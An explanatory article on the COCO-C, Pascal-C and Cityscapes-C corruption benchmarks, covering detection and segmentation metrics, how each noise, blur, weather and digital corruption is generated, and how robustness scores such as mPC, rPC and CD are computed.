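# Synthetic corruption benchmarks for 2D object detection and semantic segmentation: COCO-C, Pascal-C and Cityscapes-C

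## What do these benchmarks test, and where did they come from?

COCO-C, Pascal-C and Cityscapes-C are computer vision benchmarks that measure how much accuracy a model loses when image quality drops. Each one starts from the test images of an established dataset (COCO, PASCAL VOC or Cityscapes), to which a program adds noise, blur, simulated weather such as snow, or digital damage such as heavy compression. Researchers call these changes corruptions. A corruption normally leaves the content of the picture recognisable to a person, and it comes in five severity levels, from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest). "Clean" refers to the original images and to a model's score on them.

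These benchmarks were created because a car's camera has to work in fog, in the dark and with its own sensor noise, whereas the datasets behind most published scores consist largely of sharp pictures taken in good conditions. A high score on those pictures is weak evidence that a model will work in bad weather or poor light.

### The tasks

A photograph taken through a windscreen might show two parked cars, one partly hiding the other, and a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, surrounded by road, buildings and sky. An image classifier assigns one label to the whole picture, such as "street". An object detector must find every object of the classes it knows and place a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each. Here it should output two boxes labelled "car" and one labelled "person", each with a confidence score, and no box for the road or sky.

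Instance segmentation replaces the rectangle with the object's outline, so each car has its own mask covering only its pixels. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel in the image, including road and sky, but does not distinguish between objects of the same class, so the two overlapping cars form a single region of "car" pixels.

*Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) separates "things", such as cars and people, which can be counted, from "stuff", such as grass and sky, which has no clear boundary. The detection benchmarks cover only things. Semantic segmentation also includes stuff, which fills much of the frame in a street scene.

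### The scores

Detection and segmentation scores are both based on intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a car measures 100 by 50 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The predicted box counts as a correct detection under the usual standard of an IoU of at least 0.5, which Lin and colleagues also apply.

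A detector can output any number of boxes, so its score has to penalise both missed objects and false alarms. Average precision (AP) accounts for both. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, calculated by adding boxes in order of confidence, highest first. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Suppose the test images contain four cars, and the model outputs four boxes that are, in order of confidence, a hit, a hit, a false alarm and a hit. Precision at the three hits is 1, 1 and 3/4. The model never finds the fourth car, which contributes 0. Each car accounts for a quarter of the recall, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, or 69%. Official scoring programs sample the curve at fixed points, which changes the result slightly.

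AP50 is this figure at an IoU threshold of 50%. COCO's standard version, written simply AP, averages over thresholds from 50% to 95% in steps of five points, so it also rewards tight boxes. If the last hit in the example is the shifted box with an IoU of 0.67, and the first two boxes fit almost perfectly, the result stays the same at the four thresholds up to 65%. From 70% upwards, the shifted box counts as a false alarm and the result falls to 50%. The average over all ten thresholds is 57.5%, compared with an AP50 of 69%. With several classes, AP is also averaged over the classes, and some papers then call it mAP.

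Semantic segmentation has no boxes to rank. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, count pixels over the whole test set and compute for each class

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP is the number of pixels that rightly received the class, FP the number that wrongly received it, and FN the number that should have received it and did not. The mean over classes is the mIoU. Take a toy test set of 1,000 pixels: 800 of road, 150 of car and 50 of person. The model labels 30 of the person pixels as road and 10 of the road pixels as car, and gets the rest right. The IoU is 790/830 = 0.95 for road, 150/160 = 0.94 for car and 20/50 = 0.40 for person. That makes an mIoU of 76%, although 96% of the pixels carry the correct label.

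The mIoU gives every class equal weight, so the road doesn't dominate the score just because it covers more pixels than pedestrians do. Within a class, however, larger objects count for more, and one nearby car can outweigh many distant ones. Cordts and colleagues considered this a problem for street scenes and proposed a second score that gives more weight to the pixels of small objects and less to those of large ones, so that finding a distant car matters as much as finding a near one. The corruption benchmark for segmentation nevertheless uses the plain mIoU.

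### The datasets

PASCAL VOC is a series of datasets from 2005 to 2012, with 20 categories of everyday objects such as person, car, dog and sofa. Pascal-C uses the 2007 test set. COCO is larger, with 80 categories in its released form. Its images contain an average of 7.7 labelled objects, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC, and the objects are smaller on average. Lin and colleagues tested a detector trained on PASCAL VOC on uncorrupted images from both datasets, and its average score fell from 29.6% on PASCAL VOC to 16.9% on COCO. COCO-C uses COCO's 2017 validation set, val2017.

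Cityscapes contains street scenes recorded by a car-mounted camera in 50 cities, most of them in Germany. Annotators outlined everything in 5,000 of the images, which took more than an hour and a half per image on average. The organisers split these into 2,975 images for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, and they score models on 19 classes. Annotators also labelled each human and vehicle separately, so the same images can be used for detection. The organisers of COCO and Cityscapes withhold their test annotations, so outside researchers usually score models on the validation sets. The corrupted versions of both datasets use the validation sets too.

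Cordts and colleagues recorded while driving in spring, summer and autumn, but deliberately not in heavy rain or snow, which they thought required specialised methods and datasets. Even within these mild conditions, one of their networks scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set. They suspected this was due to the softer light of cloudy autumn days.

### From blur studies to benchmarks

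*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) tested four image classifiers on 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, the standard classification dataset with 1,000 classes. The pictures were blurred, made noisy, lowered in contrast or compressed. Accuracy stayed fairly high under low contrast, and under compression down to very low quality settings, but blur and noise reduced it far more. Under very strong noise, average accuracy fell below 20% on pictures that people still recognise easily.

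Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, studied blur alone, but tested segmentation as well as classification. A segmentation network's mIoU fell from 70.0% on sharp PASCAL VOC 2012 images to 23.1% under their strongest simulated defocus blur. They also noted that ImageNet and PASCAL VOC consist of photographs that people chose to upload to Flickr, often the best of several attempts, so the usual tests rarely include failed shots.

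Results of this kind were hard to compare because each group chose its own distortions and how strong to make them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a common set, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital) to the ImageNet validation images. Each corruption has five severity levels, giving 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a fixed set would make it harder for researchers to change the criteria or report only favourable results.

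ImageNet-C covers only classification. In the summer of 2019, two German groups extended the idea to tasks that also require locating things in an image. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Tübingen, applies the same 15 corruptions at five severity levels to three detection datasets to create Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. It ranks detectors by mPC, the average score over all corruptions and levels, and also reports rPC, which is mPC divided by the score on clean images. An appendix gives results for instance segmentation, which are similar to those for bounding boxes.

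Kamann and Rother (2019) of Heidelberg University corrupted images from Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC 2012 and ADE20K (150 classes) for *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, producing almost 400,000 images. They thought the ImageNet-C corruptions lacked realism and added some of their own, for a total of 19.

| Group | Clean images | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues | VOC2007 test (Pascal-C) | boxes | AP50 |
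| Michaelis and colleagues | COCO val2017 (COCO-C) | boxes | AP |
| Michaelis and colleagues | Cityscapes validation, 500 images (Cityscapes-C) | boxes | AP |
| Kamann and Rother | Cityscapes validation, 500 images | pixel labels | mIoU |
| Kamann and Rother | VOC 2012 validation, 1,449 images | pixel labels | mIoU |
| Kamann and Rother | ADE20K validation, 2,000 images | pixel labels | mIoU |

The name Cityscapes-C now refers to two different tests. Michaelis and colleagues coined it for an object detection test. Kamann and Rother describe their segmentation test as using corrupted variants of the Cityscapes validation set, and researchers now call that kind of test Cityscapes-C as well. Both tests start from the same 500 photographs, but they use different sets of corruptions and require different outputs from the model. Their scores can't be compared because detection is measured in AP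 and segmentation in mIoU. On the clean images, for example, the widely used detector Faster R-CNN reaches an AP of 36.4%, while the segmentation model DeepLabv3+, built on a comparable network, reaches an mIoU of 76.6%. The labels Cityscapes-C (detection) and Cityscapes-C (segmentation) distinguish the two tests. The PASCAL VOC tests can be confused in a similar way, since Michaelis and colleagues used the 2007 edition and Kamann and Rother used the 2012 edition.

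New benchmarks in this format were still appearing in 2026. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) applied eight corruptions at five levels to 2,026 pictures of camouflaged objects, and cited existing detection and segmentation benchmarks as precedents. Three published models, run with their public weights, kept 84% to 88% of their clean-image score on Dice, an overlap measure closely related to IoU.

### Clean training, corrupted testing

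In all these benchmarks, models are trained on clean images and tested on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on their corruptions and ask anyone who does so to declare it. Training can still include ordinary data augmentation, such as cropping and mirroring, and distortions outside the benchmark's set. Kamann and Rother define robustness in the same terms, as training a model on clean data and then validating it on corrupted data.

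Michaelis and colleagues set aside four extra corruptions for developers who may want to check their work before the final test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and a change in colour saturation. Kamann and Rother include the same four among the 19 corruptions in their segmentation test. A developer who tunes a model on these four, as Michaelis and colleagues allow, and then reports scores on Kamann and Rother's test has therefore already worked with some of its corruptions.

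The experiments of Vasiljevic and colleagues show why the rule matters. When they trained their segmentation network further on a mix of sharp and blurred pictures, its mIoU under the strongest blur rose from 23.1% to 43.0%, while its mIoU on sharp images fell by 1.8 points. The gain is useful to anyone who expects blur, but as a test result it mainly shows that the network has learned this kind of blur, and the benchmarks are meant to stand in for conditions that nobody foresaw. Sayem trained their own model on the eight kinds of corruption used in the test, and it kept 92.3% of its clean score. Without that training it kept 86.5%, which is within the range of the three published models.

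Corruption tests also differ from adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for a small change to the input that makes a particular model fail, often a change too faint for a person to see. A corruption follows a fixed recipe that takes no account of the model under test. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference in two formulas. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with the true label $y$, corruption robustness is

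$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,P(f(c(x)) = y)\,\right]$$

which is the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the corruptions $c$ in a set $C$. Adversarial robustness is commonly

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

which is the same probability under the most damaging change $\delta$ whose size stays below a small budget $b$. An average can be high while the minimum is close to zero, so a good score on COCO-C is no evidence that a detector would withstand an attack. Nor does resistance to tiny changes guarantee anything about thick snow, which alters an image far beyond such a budget. Dodge and Karam preferred to study ordinary distortions because a camera is unlikely to run into carefully chosen noise in practice. That is a fair reason as long as nobody is trying to fool the camera.

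## How is a clean image turned into a corrupted one?

Each corruption is a short function that takes only an image and a severity level and returns an image of the same size. It receives no distances, object labels or information about the camera.

A colour photograph stores three values per pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. Most of the corruption functions divide these values by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, and clip any result outside this range. The examples below use the 0-to-1 scale. Each function contains five sets of constants, one for each severity level. The constants given here are the ImageNet-C settings for ordinary photographs, taken from the code of yamle, a Python library whose developers adapted the ImageNet-C functions to other image sizes.

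### Noise

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every colour value of every pixel:

$$y = \mathrm{clip}(x + \varepsilon,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The severity level sets the standard deviation σ, which rises from 0.08 at level 1 to 0.38 at level 5. Suppose a pixel has a mid-grey value of 0.5 and the random draw is 1.5 standard deviations above zero. At level 1, the draw adds 0.12, giving 0.62, a slightly lighter grey. At level 5, it adds 0.57, giving 1.07, which the function clips to 1, or full brightness. About 19% of mid-grey values are clipped to 0 or 1 at level 5, compared with practically none at level 1.

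A common measure of the damage is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), given in decibels (dB). It compares the full range of values with the mean squared error (MSE) between the clean and the corrupted image. On the 0-to-1 scale,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A lower PSNR means more damage. At 20 dB the typical error is a tenth of the full range, and every 6 dB less doubles it. Without clipping, the MSE of Gaussian noise would simply be σ², so level 1 would give 10 log₁₀(1/0.0064) = 21.9 dB. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured the actual values on COCO images:

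| Level | σ | σ on the 0–255 scale | PSNR without clipping (calculated) | PSNR measured on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 21.9 dB | 22.3 dB |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 18.4 dB | 19.0 dB |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 14.9 dB | 15.8 dB |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 11.7 dB | 13.1 dB |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 8.4 dB | 10.6 dB |

The measured PSNR is higher at every level because clipping removes part of the noise. It stops a bright patch of sky from getting much brighter or a deep shadow from getting much darker. The effect grows with the noise, and at level 5 it reduces the typical error from 97 to about 75 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

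Shot noise imitates a sensor that counts individual particles of light. The function treats a pixel value $x$ as an expected count of $cx$, draws a random count from a Poisson distribution with that mean, and divides it by $c$. The constant $c$ is the expected count for a fully bright value, and it falls from 60 at level 1 to 3 at level 5. At level 5, a colour value can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and a mid-grey value has a 22% chance of becoming 0. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{x/c}$ before clipping, so bright areas receive more noise than dark ones, and pure black stays black.

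Impulse noise, also known as salt-and-pepper noise, sets some values to 0 or 1 at random. It replaces 3% of values at level 1 and 27% at level 5.

### Blur

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels in a disc around it, roughly as an out-of-focus lens spreads a point of light into a small circle. The disc's radius grows from 3 pixels at level 1, where it covers about 29 pixels, to 10 pixels at level 5, where it covers about 317. The blur is the same across the whole image, whereas a real lens keeps objects at one distance sharp and blurs those nearer or farther away.

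Glass blur imitates frosted glass. The function blurs the image slightly, swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour, and blurs the result again. The severity level sets the width of the blur, how far a pixel can move, and the number of rounds of swapping. Levels 1 to 5 use 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2 rounds, so a higher level doesn't always shuffle the image more thoroughly.

Motion blur smears the image along a straight line, as when the camera moves during the exposure. For each image, the function picks a random direction within a 90-degree range. In the yamle version, the line is 21 pixels long at level 1, 31 pixels at levels 2 to 4 and 41 pixels at level 5. From level 2 to level 4, only the weighting changes, and pixels farther along the line count for more as the level rises.

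Zoom blur imitates a camera that moves quickly towards the scene. The function enlarges the image in small steps, crops each enlarged copy to the original size, and averages all the copies with the original. The maximum enlargement is about 10% at level 1 and 30% at level 5. The centre stays in place, while everything else streaks outwards. At level 5, a detail 100 pixels from the centre is smeared over the next 30 pixels.

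### Weather

The snow function fills an empty layer with random noise and enlarges it so that single grains become flakes. It sets everything below a threshold to black and smears the remaining flakes into streaks with the motion blur described above. It then makes the scene paler by mixing each pixel with a whitened version of itself. At level 5 the mix is 55% original and 45% whitened, which raises a mid-grey of 0.5 to 0.84 before any snow is added. At level 1 the same grey rises to 0.65. Finally, the function adds the snow layer to the picture twice, the second time rotated by 180 degrees, to get more flakes from the same random pattern.

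Frost comes from photographs. The function picks a picture of frost at random, cuts out a random piece of the right size, and adds it to the image:

$$y = \mathrm{clip}(a \cdot \text{image} + b \cdot \text{frost})$$

The weights $(a, b)$ are (1, 0.4) at level 1 and (0.6, 0.75) at level 5. They always add up to more than 1, so the result clips to white wherever both the scene and the ice are bright. The code lists six frost pictures but picks randomly from only the first five.

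Fog is a computed cloud pattern laid over the whole picture. An algorithm called diamond-square produces the pattern $p$, a patchy grey texture with values from 0 to 1. It assigns random values to widely spaced points, fills in the points between them with averages plus some random variation, and repeats this at ever finer scales. If $m$ is the brightest value in the image and $a$ the strength of the fog, the result is

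$$y = (x + a\,p)\cdot\frac{m}{m + a}$$

The pattern determines how much brightness each pixel gains. The fraction at the end, which is the same for every pixel, reduces the contrast. For an image that contains pure white ($m = 1$), the fraction is 0.4 at level 1 ($a = 1.5$) and 0.25 at level 5 ($a = 3$).

Suppose a dark car with a pixel value of 0.2 stands on a road with a value of 0.5. Level 5 fog shrinks the difference between them from 0.3 to 0.075, whether the car is 10 metres away or 100. Real fog reduces contrast much more at longer distances. Michaelis and colleagues also tested their detectors on Foggy Cityscapes, a separate dataset of simulated fog whose density is given as an attenuation coefficient β. A share $e^{-\beta d}$ of the contrast survives over a distance of $d$ metres. At the densest setting, β = 0.02 per metre, the difference between car and road would be 0.25 at 10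 metres and 0.04 at 100 metres. The fog in COCO-C therefore hides near objects too much relative to far ones. Ordinary photographs don't record distances, so the fog can hardly account for them.

Brightness is also part of the weather family. The function converts the image to a colour model that separates brightness from hue and saturation, then adds between 0.1 (level 1) and 0.5 (level 5) to the brightness. At level 5, every grey tone above the middle of the range turns pure white, and detail within those tones disappears. The function only brightens images, and none of the 15 functions simulates night or rain.

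### Digital damage

The contrast function pulls every pixel value towards the average of its colour channel. It keeps 40% of the distance from the average at level 1 and 5% at level 5. At level 5, an image that used the full range from 0 to 255 spans about 13 steps. Because the finished image is stored as whole numbers, most of the original shades merge, and stretching the contrast afterwards can't bring them back.

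The elastic transform first skews the whole image by moving three reference points at random, then shifts each pixel by a small amount that varies smoothly across the image. At levels 1 and 2 the skew dominates, with the reference points moving by up to 10% and 20% of the image size in each direction. From level 3 onwards they move by at most 2%, and most of the distortion is a fine ripple from the pixel shifts, which are about two pixels at level 5 on a 224-pixel image. Becker and colleagues point out that the ground-truth boxes stay where they were, so part of the measured drop in performance comes from labels that no longer fit the image.

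Pixelation shrinks the image and enlarges it again without smoothing. At level 5, the shrunken image has a quarter of the original width and height, so each block of 4 by 4 pixels in the result has a single colour. JPEG compression saves the image at a low quality setting and reloads it. The setting falls from 25 at level 1 to 7 at level 5, on a scale that goes up to 100.

The following table gives the main settings of each corruption. Snow, fog and the elastic transform have others that change at the same time.

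| Corruption | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | expected count at full brightness | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | share of values replaced | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Defocus blur | disc radius (pixels) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Glass blur | width of the blur (pixels) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
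| Glass blur | farthest move of a pixel in one swap | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Glass blur | rounds of swapping | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Motion blur | radius / spread (pixels) | 10 / 3 | 15 / 5 | 15 / 8 | 15 / 12 | 20 / 15 |
| Zoom blur | largest enlargement (approx.) | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Snow | share of unwhitened image | 80% | 70% | 70% | 65% | 55% |
| Frost | weight of the image | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
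| Frost | weight of the frost picture | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Fog | strength $a$ | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Brightness | amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | share of contrast kept | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Elastic transform | largest shift of a reference point | 10% | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Pixelation | side length of the small version | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
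| JPEG compression | quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

### The imagecorruptions library

The original ImageNet-C functions were written for classifiers and require images of exactly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, according to the PyPI description of a packaged version, *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*. Photographs in COCO and PASCAL VOC vary in shape, and 2% to 3% are greyscale, so Michaelis and colleagues rewrote the functions and published them as a library called imagecorruptions.

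Hendrycks and Dietterich had separate scripts for different image sizes, and many of their functions only worked on square images. The new versions accept images of any height and width, as well as greyscale images. The frost function enlarges its ice photographs when the input image is too big for them. Motion blur, which the snow function also uses, originally relied on ImageMagick, a separate program that Python's usual installation tools couldn't supply. Michaelis and colleagues replaced ImageMagick with their own Python code.

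They do not mention adjusting the strengths for larger images. In yamle's code, most corruptions use one set of constants for all sizes above 64 pixels, so the same blur level is milder, relative to the picture, on a street scene than on an ImageNet photograph. A defocus disc of radius 10 is 21 pixels wide, which is 9% of the width of an ImageNet-C image but only 2% of the height of a 1,024-pixel-high Cityscapes frame. The code uses different constants for smaller images, such as a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.38 for the strongest Gaussian noise on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

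According to the PyPI page for *imagecorruptions*, the user can corrupt an image with one line of code, by calling the function `corrupt` with the image, the name or number of a corruption, and a severity level. Two nested loops, over the 15 corruptions and the five severity levels, produce the whole benchmark.

Nine of the 15 functions use random numbers: the three kinds of noise, glass blur, motion blur, snow, frost, fog and the elastic transform. Two researchers who run the library will get different snowflakes and noise unless they fix the random number generator's starting point, or seed. imgaug, another Python library with the same corruptions, lets users set the seed. The maintainers of ImageNet-C published the finished images instead. In their project notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, they strongly prefer these files to corruptions computed in memory because everyone then tests on identical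 pictures.

### The four validation corruptions

The library also contains the four extra corruptions that Michaelis and colleagues set aside for checking a model during development.

Speckle noise multiplies the random number by the pixel's own value before adding it, so the noise is proportional to brightness. Its standard deviation rises from 15% to 60% of the pixel value. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average in which nearby pixels count most, and its width grows from 1 to 6 pixels.

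Spatter imitates splashes on the lens. The function smooths a layer of random noise and keeps only the peaks, which form irregular blobs. At levels 1 to 3 it colours them pale turquoise, like water. At levels 4 and 5 the blobs are brown, like mud, and hide what is behind them.

Saturate changes the strength of the colours. Levels 1 and 2 reduce saturation to 30% and 10% of the original, leaving a nearly grey picture. Level 3 doubles it, and levels 4 and 5 multiply it by 5 and 20 and then add a small amount, so even faint tints turn garish.

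For users who insist on training with the 15 standard corruptions, the PyPI page recommends using the four validation corruptions for the final test. The result isn't comparable with an ordinary COCO-C score, which covers the 15 standard corruptions.

### The segmentation set

Kamann and Rother's segmentation benchmark uses 19 corruptions. It shares 12 with the detection benchmarks and adds the four validation corruptions and three of Kamann and Rother's own. It omits the detection benchmarks' zoom blur, elastic transform and pixelation.

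| Group | Detection benchmarks | Kamann and Rother |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle, intensity-dependent |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom | defocus, glass, motion, Gaussian, lens (PSF) |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | snow, frost, fog, spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG | contrast, brightness, saturate, JPEG |
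| Geometric | none | barrel distortion |

Brightness counts as weather in one benchmark and as a digital corruption in the other, so their "weather" averages cover different corruptions.

Kamann and Rother's three additions all imitate faults of real cameras. The first is a noise model that depends on how bright each pixel is. In ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise is equally strong in dark and bright areas, while shot and speckle noise are weaker in dark areas. Kamann and Rother observe that in real cameras the dark parts of a picture are the noisiest. One reason is that a camera brightens the shadows when it converts the sensor's readings into a viewable picture, which also amplifies their noise. The model therefore works in linear colour space, which represents the values before this conversion. It adds separate brightness and colour noise there and makes the noise stronger where the image is dark.

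The second addition is lens blur. A lens spreads every point of light into a small spot, and its point spread function (PSF) describes that spot, which usually varies across the image. Kamann and Rother computed three PSFs with Zemax, a program for designing optical systems, and applied them to the Cityscapes images. The resulting blur increases with distance from the centre of the image, whereas defocus blur and Gaussian blur are the same everywhere.

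Their third is barrel distortion, the effect of a wide-angle lens that makes straight lines bulge outwards. A fourth-degree polynomial determines how far each pixel moves towards or away from the centre. Kamann and Rother warp the true labels in the same way as the image, so each pixel label still lies on the object it belongs to. The detection benchmarks do not do this for their elastic transform. Warping the labels is easier in segmentation because they are themselves an image and can go through the same function. For detection, someone would have to fit new rectangles around the distorted objects.

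### The number of images and the cost of a test

COCO-C contains 75 corrupted versions of each clean image, so the 5,000 images in COCO's validation set become 375,000. Cityscapes-C (detection) also has 75 versions per image, which turns the 500 Cityscapes validation images into 37,500. Cityscapes-C (segmentation) would have 47,500 images if all 19 of its corruptions had five levels, but the lens blur has only three versions.

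The corrupted images need no new annotation because the labels of the clean images still apply. This saves considerable work for Cityscapes, whose detailed labels are slow to draw. However, a full test takes much more computing time, because the model runs over the validation set 76 times, including once on the clean images. A detector that processes ten images per second needs about eight minutes for the clean COCO images and ten and a half hours for the clean and corrupted ones together. At the same speed, Cityscapes-C (detection) takes just over an hour. Researchers who compare many variants of a model must repeat the full test for each one, though they can divide the work among several processors because each combination of corruption and level is a separate run.

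Most of the corruption functions are quick, but the original glass blur is slow because it swaps pixels one at a time in a Python loop. Its five levels require ten passes over each image in total. If every COCO image measured 640 by 480 pixels, the whole of COCO-C would need about 15 billion swaps. In yamle, a faster calculation replaces the loop and handles all the pixels in a pass at once. Storing the corrupted images avoids repeating the work for every model but requires disk space for 75 copies of the dataset.

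## How is robustness turned into a number?

A full run of a detection benchmark gives each model 75 scores on corrupted images and one on the clean images. Michaelis and colleagues condense the 75 into one number, the mean performance under corruption:

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\,\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}$$

Here $c$ is one of the 15 corruptions and $s$ is one of the five severity levels. The score $P_{c,s}$ is the model's AP50 on Pascal-C, or its AP on the other two benchmarks, measured on the whole test set after corruption $c$ is applied at level $s$. The formula averages all 75 scores.

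The relative performance under corruption divides this by the clean score:

$$\mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

A detector with an rPC of 50% keeps half of its clean score on average.

The benchmark ranks models by mPC. A model can raise its mPC either by detecting objects better in general, which also raises its clean score, or by losing less performance when images are corrupted. Because mPC alone doesn't show which of these happened, Michaelis and colleagues ask for the clean score and rPC with every submission.

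The rPC would be a poor basis for a ranking. A detector with an AP of 2% on both clean and corrupted images is useless, but its rPC is 100%. The rPC also rises when the clean AP improves and the number of points lost to corruption stays the same. With a loss of 18 points, the rPC is 50% for a clean AP of 36% and 56% for a clean AP of 41%. This happens in practice, because detectors with different backbones lose roughly the same number of points.

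### An example: training on painted images

Michaelis and colleagues tested stylised training, a simple way to make detectors more robust. A program repaints each training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The objects take on the painting's colours and brushwork but keep their shapes and positions, so the boxes still fit. The idea came from image classification, where networks trained on ordinary photographs rely heavily on texture. Many corruptions damage texture but leave shapes visible, so a network that has learned to use shape should cope better.

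The repainting method, AdaIN, uses a network to turn a photograph and a painting into features. It shifts and rescales the photograph's features so that their mean and spread match those of the painting's features, and a second network converts the result back into an image. The method uses none of the 15 test corruptions, so it complies with the benchmark's rules.

Michaelis and colleagues trained the same detector, Faster R-CNN, on the ordinary images (standard), on the repainted ones (stylised), and on both sets together (combined). All scores are percentages.

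| Benchmark | Training images | Clean score | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-C (AP) | standard | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2 |
| COCO-C (AP) | stylised | 21.5 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 65.6 |
| COCO-C (AP) | combined | 34.6 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 58.9 |
| Pascal-C (AP50) | standard | 80.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 | 60.4 |
| Pascal-C (AP50) | stylised | 68.0 | 50.0 | 18.0 | 73.5 |
| Pascal-C (AP50) | combined | 80.4 | 56.2 | 24.2 | 69.9 |
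| Cityscapes-C (detection, AP) | standard | 36.4 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 33.4 |
| Cityscapes-C (detection, AP) | stylised | 28.5 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 51.5 |
| Cityscapes-C (detection, AP) | combined | 36.3 | 17.2 | 19.1 | 47.4 |

On COCO-C, the stylised model has the best rPC of the three but the worst mPC. It loses only 7.4 points under corruption, but its clean AP is just 21.5%, so choosing a detector by rPC would mean picking the weakest one. The stylised model also has the best rPC on Pascal-C and Cityscapes-C (detection), where its mPC is higher than the standard model's.

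The combined model has the highest mPC on all three benchmarks. It leads the standard model by 7.6 points on Pascal-C (16% of the standard model's mPC), 2.2 on COCO-C (12%) and 5.0 on Cityscapes-C detection (41%). The last percentage is large mainly because the standard model scores so low on corrupted street scenes. The combined training set is twice as big, and the training setup simply adds a second folder of images, so this model probably trained for longer, which may explain part of its lead.

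Whether the combined model is the better choice depends on how many of its input images are corrupted. On COCO it scores 1.7 points lower on clean images and 2.2 points higher on corrupted ones. If a share $q$ of the images is corrupted, the gain outweighs the loss when $2.2q > 1.7(1-q)$, or $q$ is above about 44%. This estimate is rough because the AP of a mixed set isn't exactly the average of the two APs. On PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, where the clean score falls by only 0.1 points, a share of about 2% is enough. The calculation requires both the clean score and mPC.

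Instance segmentation shows the same pattern. On COCO, the standard version of Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines objects, has an rPC of 49.4% and an mPC of 16.9%. Stylised training raises the rPC to 64.1% but lowers the mPC to 13.2%. Combined training gives the highest mPC, at 19.0%.

Michaelis and colleagues also tried using repainted images only in pretraining, when the backbone learns to classify ImageNet pictures. Pretraining on both ordinary and repainted pictures raised the detector's mPC by 4.9 points on Pascal-C and 0.5 on COCO-C. These gains are smaller than those from combined training on the detection images, although this experiment used a slightly older detector design.

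### Comparison with a reference model

Kamann and Rother score segmentation models by their errors. They define the degradation $D$ as 1 − mIoU, so a model with an mIoU of 54% has a degradation of 46%. The corruption degradation (CD) of a model $f$ under corruption $c$ is

$$\mathrm{CD}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} D_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} D_{s,c}^{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

where $D_{s,c}^f$ is the model's degradation at severity level $s$, and $D_{s,c}^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is that of a fixed reference model on the same images. A CD below 100% means that the model makes less error than the reference.

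The relative corruption degradation (rCD) subtracts each model's clean degradation first:

$$\mathrm{rCD}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(D_{s,c}^f - D_{\mathrm{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(D_{s,c}^{\mathrm{ref}} - D_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{ref}}\right)}$$

Each bracket is the number of mIoU points a model loses to the corruption, so an rCD below 100% means the model loses fewer points than the reference.

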